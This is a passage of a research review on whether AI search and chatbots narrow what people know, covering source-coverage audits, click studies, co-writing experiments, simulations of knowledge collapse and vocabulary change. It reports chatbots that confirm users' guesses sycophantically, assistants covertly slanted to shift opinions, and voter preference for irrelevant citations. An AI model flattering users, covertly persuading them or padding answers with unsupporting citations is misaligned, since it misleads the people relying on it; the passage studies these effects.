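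Ordinary search did better when a query was vague or ambiguous. The systems agreed least about which concepts to include on these queries, and on the tenth of queries with the least agreement, ordinary search typically covered 67 per cent of the concepts, compared with 55 per cent for AI Overviews. Someone who types "what is an example of inequality?" might mean income, race or mathematics, and a list of ten results can cover several meanings. The comparison leaves out the full text of the web pages, which contains more concepts but also more irrelevant material. It is therefore consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that full web pages contain more distinct claims than models' answers, even when the models have search results.

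Kirsten and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions from real users. The AI systems answered yes 55 per cent of the time, no 19 per cent, and gave a mixed answer 26 per cent. For ordinary search, the researchers labelled each of the top ten results separately, and all ten agreed on only 16 per cent of questions. This suggests that a results page shows more disagreement than an AI answer, but the test favours ordinary search because ten results have more chances to differ than one answer. A single mixed answer can also explain a disagreement that a reader would otherwise have to piece together from several pages.

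Grossman and colleagues' study provides more direct evidence from 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6 per cent of Gemini's answers. Some of these Overviews gave both sides further down, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have seen only one. Google makes both products and builds AI Overviews on a Gemini model, so related models from one company can treat controversy very differently. The difference could come from training, instructions or the sources each system retrieved.

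The answer can also change when someone asks again. Kirsten and colleagues tested the models with randomness set as low as each system allowed, and between 9 and 27 per cent of answers still switched between yes, no and mixed within five minutes. AI Overviews gave opposite answers when asked twice whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. Each reader sees only one answer, even though the answers vary across the public, as with Model B in the earlier example.

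### What users reward

Votes on the website Search Arena are evidence of what users prefer in a cited answer. People ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI search systems and can vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used in reward modelling, to estimate how much each feature of an answer contributed to its chance of winning.

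People favoured longer answers and answers with more citations. The researchers had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations predicted people's preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in either kind would win about 57 per cent of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

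If a developer trained a model on these votes with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.27 would multiply an answer's odds by about 15 at the RLHF optimum. Voters' mild preference for irrelevant citations could therefore become a strong tendency in the model to include them. Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes, though they suggest using them to build reward models.

The votes show a correlation, and the apparent preference for irrelevant citations could partly reflect a preference for longer answers, which contain more claims to cite. But Aral and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

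The type of source mattered less. After allowing for the number of citations, users slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community platforms such as Substack, and social media. They slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles are too general or out of date for questions about recent events. The coefficients all had a magnitude of about 0.06 or 0.07, which would shift an even split in users' preferences between two answers to about 52 to 48.

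Yang used the same data to test whether the reliability or politics of cited news sources affected people's votes. Neither had a significant effect in the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, though a sample of this size could miss effects as small as those for Wikipedia or social media. The result gives no evidence that training on such votes would push a model towards reliable outlets or a wider political range.

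### How often people open the sources

Few people follow the citations that could make up for a narrow answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of the participants' 68,879 Google queries produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1 per cent of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of these visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an overview than after visiting one without.

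The researchers recorded at most three cited sources per overview, so they may have missed clicks on others. AI Overviews also tend to appear when people search for answers to questions, which they may find without opening a page. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers adjusted for the form and length of the query, but the study was observational, so other differences between the searches could still explain it.

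*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives stronger evidence, from a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 US participants installed a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from some of them. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 38 per cent fewer clicks on ordinary results than those who could not (0.38 per search, compared with 0.61). In a later account for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revise the fall to 39.8 per cent and report that links inside AI Overviews received about 8 per cent of all clicks. The 8 per cent figure is compatible with Pew's 1 per cent, which is a share of visits, most of which led to no click.

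People whose AI Overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches. The experiment also sent some participants to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which none of the source audits above covers. Those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less than the control group, but many others dropped out or bypassed it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

UCLA Anderson Review cites more recent figures from the research company SparkToro, which found that up to 68 per cent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. The figure includes searches with no AI Overview.

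Low click rates do not by themselves show that AI Overviews leave people less informed. Even when no Overview appeared, Pew's participants clicked an ordinary result on only 15 per cent of visits, and on the rest they probably read little more than titles and snippets. For people who would not have clicked, a summary of eight pages may contain more than they would otherwise have read. People who would have opened a page lose its detail and context. They benefit from the less familiar sources behind the summary only if the model includes what those sources add.

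## Experiments on people who read and write with AI

In experiments, people who write with AI produce work that is somewhat more alike than that of people who write alone, and a slanted assistant can change both what they write and what they think. Opinions shift much less when the subject comes up only in the course of ordinary chatbot use. People can also ignore or edit a narrow answer, or may already know what it leaves out, so it may have little effect on them. Most of the experiments compare AI with no AI, or use a chatbot that researchers told to be slanted, so they provide little evidence about preference training in particular.

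### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

One early experiment is relevant to the effects of training because it included both a base model and a model tuned on human feedback. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced freelance writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3, the base model, and one with OpenAI's InstructGPT, the tuned model. Both models are now very old.

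When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times in each assisted essay but did not have to use any. They wrote ten essays on each of ten topics in each setting, 300 in all. With either model, writers accepted roughly 70 per cent of the suggestions they requested, and the model supplied about a third of the finished text.

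To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven per essay. They measured how much each essay's points overlapped in wording with those of the other essays on the same topic. They also pooled the points from each setting, merged very similar ones, and calculated the number of distinct points left as a share of the total.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
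|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, merging only close matches | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct key points, merging looser matches | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model, and they contained fewer distinct points. The difference in overlap between essays written with GPT-3 and those written without a model was small enough to be chance. Even with InstructGPT, the share of distinct points fell by only five or six percentage points, so most of the variety remained. The test for overlap probably overstates the certainty of its result, because it treats the essays' scores as independent even though every pair of essays contributes to two scores. The result for distinct points comes from a permutation test, which is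 less affected by this problem.

The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell which text came from the writer and which from the model. They credited a key point to the model if it had supplied more than half of the sentence that best matched that point. Points from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3, but the writers' own points were equally varied with either model. InstructGPT's five suggestions also overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did. The essays therefore converged because writers inserted similar text from the model.

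This is the most direct experimental evidence that tuning a model on feedback can narrow what a group of people writes. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because OpenAI's tuning also used example answers. The comparison is harder to repeat with a modern chatbot, because base models converse poorly.

### Individual quality and the group's variety

Later experiments on collective variety have mostly studied creative work. In 2024 Doshi and Hauser found that story ideas from an AI model made people's stories more creative but also more alike, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extends their experiment.

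These two results are compatible because quality is measured in each piece of work and variety across the whole set. Suppose ten people are looking for ways to speed up their city's buses, and each has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of an excellent idea. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Now suppose all ten ask a chatbot and get the same suggestion, which has a 30 per cent chance of being excellent. Each person's chance has tripled, but the group's chance has fallen from 65 to 30 per cent because the ten people now have only one idea between them.

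Asking different chatbots would help only if their ideas differed. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most exercises, individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were significantly more similar to one another than the people's were. The study includes a human comparison, which the *Artificial Hivemind* tests lacked, but it covers only short creative exercises.

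The broadest summary of the experiments with people is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis that combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenising effect. Publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily, did not explain the effect. A conference paper by the same researchers, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a piece of work made with AI would score higher for similarity than one made without it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

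An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of variety, 0.863 standard deviations, but it rests on only six results, and its margin of error runs from 0.40 to 1.33. The later estimate is close to the lower end of that range and is more reliable because it draws on far more data.

Dolan explains that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Asking a chatbot how to reduce homelessness is closer to solving a defined problem, so the average across all creative tasks may understate how much proposals on such questions converge. Nobody has pooled enough experiments on policy questions to check this.

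In some of the studies, participants did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this result as preliminary because few studies tested it. If it is confirmed, AI may influence ideas that people write down unaided, an effect Padmakumar and He did not find within a single essay.

All 19 studies compared people using AI with people working without it, so their pooled result could reflect the sameness of the AI's suggestions, the effect of seeing any suggestion at all, or both. Psychologists have long known that seeing an example can constrain the ideas people have afterwards, an effect they call fixation. A shared list of ideas written by a person might also make a group's work more alike. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a comparison group whose members each received a suggestion from a different person.

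In an extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, researchers varied the AI's suggestions by prompting a model to take on ten different personas and generate 300 story plots, which they then gave to writers. The resulting stories were as varied as those that people wrote alone, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when each writer received a single plot. This suggests that using AI does not have to make a group's work more uniform, and that much depends on whether everyone receives similar suggestions.

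### Writing with a slanted assistant

Suggestions can also change which side people take. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant changed the opinions in participants' posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

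Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined how this happens. They interviewed 19 new participants while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. The analysis of those records reuses the earlier data, so it does not independently confirm the original result.

The assistant offered text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Interviewees described stopping to read it just as they were working out what to think. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than deciding what they thought about social media. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything, but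 they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested, and that selection alone could shift an essay even if every suggestion was true.

The session records show the same pattern. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and loneliness than people writing alone, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about benefits such as global connections. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in the finished essays. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words participants typed themselves, the share was still 7.5 per cent.

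Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20 per cent of essays, this would mean 50 per cent. For text that participants wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20 per cent to 29. Some of this association arose because the assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so a person who was already writing about addiction would see more suggestions about it. The difference between the two assistants is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random.

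Here the study seems to contradict Padmakumar and He, who found that the text people wrote themselves did not change, but the two studies measured different things. Padmakumar and He tested whether writers' own points became more alike with a tuned model than with a base model, and neither model was told to take a side. Bhat and colleagues looked at which topics people chose when an assistant pushed them in one direction. A person can take up a topic that someone else has raised and still argue in a distinctive way. The assistants also worked differently, since Bhat and colleagues' interrupted writers unasked, whereas Padmakumar and He's waited for a request.

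An assistant can shift people's writing without being instructed to. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI system's suggestions drew writing towards Western cultural norms. Indian participants, for example, described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. This uninstructed shift resembles the slant of ordinary chatbots more closely than the social media experiment does, but it could come from the model's pretraining data as easily as from its preference training.

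### Chatbots that confirm a guess

People often search for information in a one-sided way, even without AI. Someone worried about coffee may search for the health risks of caffeine instead of its health effects, and the search engine returns pages about risks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research showing that people neither recognise that such searches are biased nor correct for the bias. Unlike a search engine, which can return only existing pages, a chatbot can write new material to fit what the user already believes.

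Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone is trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks "any even numbers" and "even numbers that rise by two" are equally likely. Suppose also that ten times as many sequences fit the first rule as the second. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both, but a random draw from the sequences that fit the true rule is ten times as likely to produce it if that rule is the second. A person who takes it for a random draw should therefore favour the second rule by ten to one, and by a hundred to one after another sequence like it. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the person had guessed "rise by two", the example gives no evidence about which rule is right. If the true rule were "any even numbers", a random sequence that fit it would have ruled out the person's guess nine times in ten.

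They also prove a result about users in general. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the evidence a person starts with and d₁ the chatbot's example. If users state guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, and the chatbot draws each example to fit the guess, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average belief across users stays where it started, so the group learns nothing, but each person becomes more confident in their first guess over repeated exchanges.

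To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule for three-number sequences by talking to GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants started with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated the likelihood of their guess from 0 to 100. The chatbot gave them a new sequence between rounds, and its instructions differed between groups.

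| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot helped people no more than one instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also became much less confident, because the sequences kept contradicting their guesses.

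The gap between the default chatbot and the random list is large, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. In the comparisons they had planned, people using the default chatbot did worse at finding the rule than people using the contradicting one, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The difference between the confirming and contradicting groups could be due to chance. People in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the confirming group). If those who left were the most discouraged, the random group's results look somewhat better than they should.

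The default chatbot may behave as it does because raters like agreement, and preference training can pass that preference on to a model. Batista and Griffiths suggest several other reasons, including that the model treats a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. A simpler possibility is that the model offers 8-10-12 because it is the most obvious sequence after 2-4-6, which would confirm the most common guess even if the model had no tendency to agree with users. This explanation fits the result from a fifth group, who used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery.

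Guessing a number rule has low stakes, and people may respond differently when a chatbot agrees with their politics. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of increasing it. People who already hold a firm view have little room to become surer of it, which may explain part of the difference. Praise may also make people more certain in a way that extra arguments do not.

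### Persuasion in everyday use

Most experiments on opinion pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot, which guarantees exposure that might rarely happen otherwise. To measure the effect in everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

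They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. In a smaller test in the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a more favourable one.

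| What participants experienced | Shift towards the chatbot's side, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income | 0.034 |
| A discussion of social media with a favourable chatbot | 0.168, and 0.101 three weeks later |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

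This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Five weeks into the experiment, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to every group's service, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned. Overall, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

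The rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among people who received one. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

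The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference in lasting effect. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as the conversation ended, whereas many covert arguments had appeared days or weeks before the final survey. In the social media test, two-fifths of the effect had faded after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

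The social media test may be the most relevant of the three to the question of slanted default answers. A person who asks a chatbot about nuclear power has already chosen the subject, so the chatbot can give a slanted answer without having to bring the subject up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media, but the result suggests that a favourable answer to a person's question can shift their opinion modestly. Such questions may be a small part of all use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

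Users rated even the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to the opening messages of the covert conversations. A public reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than these. Preference training may therefore discourage heavy-handed advocacy, but both sets of replies were persuasive, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would discourage a mild slant.

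### Ideas, facts and opinions

The value of variety depends on what people are using AI for. A group looking for new ideas benefits when its members have different ones. When people look up facts, the harm comes from what a correct answer leaves out. Opinions can become more or less varied depending on whom the chatbot argues with. If it favours one side with everyone, it shifts the average opinion. If it argues against each user, as the covert chatbot did, it draws opposing groups closer together, and if it agrees with each user, it can push them further apart. The average opinion can therefore shift only slightly while the range of opinions changes more, and neither measures how much people know.

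Factual coverage is the least studied of the three. The number-rule experiment measured whether people found a correct answer, and the persuasion experiments measured attitudes. None tested how many sides of an issue people could describe after reading a chatbot's answer, or which serious options they had never heard of. An answer that omits every alternative to basic income might not change a person's opinion of it.

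Most of these experiments also cannot show that preference training caused an effect. Any difference between people who use a chatbot and people who don't includes the effects of pretraining and of the company's instructions to the model. In the experiments on slanted writing and covert persuasion, the slant came from the researchers' own instructions.

Olmo 3's published checkpoints would allow a more direct test, because the versions from before and after DPO can both hold a conversation. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of the two versions, let them ask it about a disputed policy, and then have them list the options and arguments they remember. The average list length would show whether this stage of preference training leaves individuals less informed, and the number of different items across each group's lists would show whether it narrows what the group knows.

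## Simulations and long-run records of feedback

The experiments followed people for a few months at most, but small effects could build up over years if people's writing feeds back into the models. Simulations show that such feedback can narrow what a population knows, although the results depend on assumptions nobody has measured. Records of real writing and speech show that people have picked up chatbots' vocabulary, but the evidence that they have also lost information is much weaker.

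When people learn about a subject from a chatbot, the articles, posts and papers they then write include what it told them and leave out what they never came across. Developers train new models on that writing, and search engines retrieve it for existing ones, so a topic that the first chatbot rarely mentioned becomes rarer still in later answers. If chatbots keep leaving out an argument about road charging, for example, fewer columnists will make it, and later models will have fewer texts to learn it from. Peter and colleagues argue that similar answers are not a problem in themselves but become one when a few systems supply much of what people know.

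Feedback can occur even if nobody trains a new model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a model that retrieves documents containing its own earlier answers. The paper also describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and bases an article on the list. An AI-writing detector would not flag the article, although its substance came from ChatGPT. Writers could always copy from Google's top results this way, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

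### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, along with a fall in how useful they think the neglected information is. Perceived usefulness matters because an archived document does little good if everyone assumes it isn't worth reading.

The simulation represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people can each draw a piece of knowledge from the whole curve, draw one with less effort from an AI version that contains only the middle, or do nothing. Choosing between the first two is like choosing between a book and a two-paragraph summary of it.

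Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent draws. People earn more if their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable when others neglect it. People estimate the value of each kind of draw from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives, assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range, and searches within it.

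Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI version cost as much as the full one. A 20 per cent discount raised it to 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth, and a 50 per cent discount raised it to 0.40. The discounts widened the gap because more people settled for the AI version, which covers only the middle of the curve.

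This result depends on how much the AI version leaves out. By default it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which on a normal curve is about 45 per cent of all knowledge. The effect was minimal with a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, which omits about 5 per cent. The result also depends on new generations arriving. Without them, public knowledge lost at most the tails that the AI version omitted, and the loss did not grow over time.

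Peterson assumes this cut towards the middle and does not derive it from preference training. Preference training can also make a rare argument more frequent if raters clearly prefer it. Typicality bias would push answers towards the middle, but nobody has measured how much of the curve a real chatbot omits. The gap in claim diversity between chatbots and web search suggests that the omission could be large, but it cannot be converted into a cut-off in standard deviations.

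*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) also models knowledge collapse, but as a result of reduced human effort rather than narrow AI answers. In this model, people who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. People who take an AI system's advice make less of this effort, so shared knowledge can shrink even if the advice is good. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can benefit society, but very accurate AI can push general knowledge below a tipping point.

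*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model's outcome depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. But it cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence for the theory.

### Models trained on one another's output

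When a model trains on text from an earlier model, rare material can disappear by chance. If 1 per cent of a model's texts mention a fact, a sample of 100 texts will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a new model that learns only from a sample without the fact cannot recover it. These losses and other errors accumulate over generations, which researchers call model collapse.

Model collapse can happen without raters or rewards. Preference training makes lower-scoring answers rarer, and it can do so in a single round. The two effects can combine if a later model learns from the narrower range of text that preference-trained models produce, as Olmo 3 may have.

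Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows the collapse. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among them at random. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally among the copies as training data for the next round, and repeated this for ten rounds. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, on genuine Wikipedia articles.

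A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it soon deteriorated. The group of 16 models began poorly and improved. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the best average score in both model families tested. The best number of models rose over the rounds, and with a model almost three times the size, it reached 16 by the tenth round.

Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn something new from another model's text but little from its own. Each model in a larger group also trains on less AI-written text, which limits the damage when that text is poor. Their follow-up tests indicate that the amount of data alone cannot explain the results.

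The study measured how well models predict Wikipedia, so it does not show how many claims or viewpoints a reader would get. Its models also differed only in the random portion of the same text they were trained on, and they received no preference training. Several commercial chatbots with similar data and preferences might protect less against collapse than one would expect from their number.

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) measured variety directly, using models that write peer reviews of scientific papers. The spread of meaning across reviews of different papers was 0.609 when none of the reviews in the training data were AI-written, 0.584 when a third were, and 0.579 when all were. The spread fell by about 5 per cent in total, and most of that fall came when the AI-written share rose from none to a third.

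### Lock-in

Feedback could also make people too confident in a shared belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a chatbot that learns a view from its users and repeats it to them. The users treat the answer as independent support and become more confident. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence, so everyone ends up counting the same evidence many times.

In their mathematical model, n people each gather their own evidence about an unknown quantity and consult one AI system. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group never settles on the truth if

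n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. At or below it, everyone eventually reaches the truth. People tend to give each source less weight as the group grows, so a large population does not necessarily cross the threshold.

The researchers also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people held views on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and broadcast a combined view, and the people then revised their own. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same model played every part, the instructions presented the authority as an expert, and the people received no new evidence. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but gives little evidence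 of how likely it is among real people.

Qiu, He and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in a year of ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, 837,989 in total. They extracted concepts from users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. If each new version of the model returns users' own ideas to them, variety should start to fall faster when the site switches versions. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches with enough data.

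Other results were mixed. Over the year, variety in these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for factors such as identity, date and language. Variety was lower after version changes on all six of their measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, and the difference on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

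A new version could handle some tasks better or attract different users, which could change what people type for reasons unrelated to feedback. The GPT-4 records also have a four-month gap. Qiu, He and colleagues say they do not know why variety dropped, and call for randomised experiments. Even if the version changes caused the drops, a narrower range of messages would not prove that users knew or believed a narrower range of things.

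### Chatbots' words in science and speech

The clearest long-run change is in vocabulary. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its trend in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and compared the projection with actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. From groups of words that appeared more often than projected, they estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts.

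The words that suddenly became common in scientific abstracts during the Covid pandemic were nearly all about content, such as "respiratory", while those that became common in 2024 were nearly all about style. This suggests that scientists used the same tools, but it is not evidence that they reported a narrower range of findings.

AI use has since grown. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full text of 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025. They projected word frequencies from 2018 to 2022 and used

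share of papers with AI help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

where q is the share of papers that contain a word and p is the share expected without AI. In December 2025, for instance, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 per cent, so AI must have helped with at least 25 per cent of them. Combining many words gave an estimate of 89 per cent for full papers. The estimate assumes that people's own vocabulary would have continued along its earlier trend.

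Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used these words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally often. This is homogenisation of language, but it may also have helped researchers publish findings they would otherwise have struggled to write up in English.

Scientists may have let a chatbot insert these words, so speech is better evidence of whether people adopt them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to select unscripted conversation. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared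 in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than expected.

In the final six months of the record, "delve" fell to 15 per cent below its expected level in those podcasts, perhaps because people had come to associate it with AI, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. In an accompanying experiment, people also kept using a chatbot's word for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup", when they later described new pictures without the chatbot. This change in wording does not change what they know about the object.

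### Variety in writing before and after ChatGPT

Writing as a whole can remain varied even when more people use the same words. In *Language models and language change*, Trott describes two opposite possibilities. Widespread use of language models could entrench a common style, or it could produce many personal styles as each person's model adapts to them. Trott judges that most of the research so far supports the first.

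*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tracked how much writers differed in the complexity of their prose, using 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer-science papers. The records run from January 2018 to November 2024, except those from Patch, which end a year earlier.

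| | Variety before ChatGPT | Variety after ChatGPT | Did AI use predict later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | Falling | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sudden drop, then falling | No clear link |
| Computer-science abstracts | Already falling | Falling nearly three times as fast | Yes |

Variety declined in computer-science abstracts, on Patch and on Reddit after ChatGPT's release, but the evidence that AI caused the decline differs. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform, and the decline on Patch has no clear link to AI use. The link on Reddit is fragile because the test uses the previous 20 months of values to predict each month, and the record covers only 83 months.

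Sourati and colleagues also had three language models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. Rewriting reduced the variation in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent across datasets and models. These reductions occurred when AI rewrote every text, and they are much larger than any measured change in what people publish. The rewritten texts kept almost all of their original meaning, as measured by embedding similarity. Embedding similarity can miss a reversed claim, but the result gives no reason to think that the loss of style removed much information.

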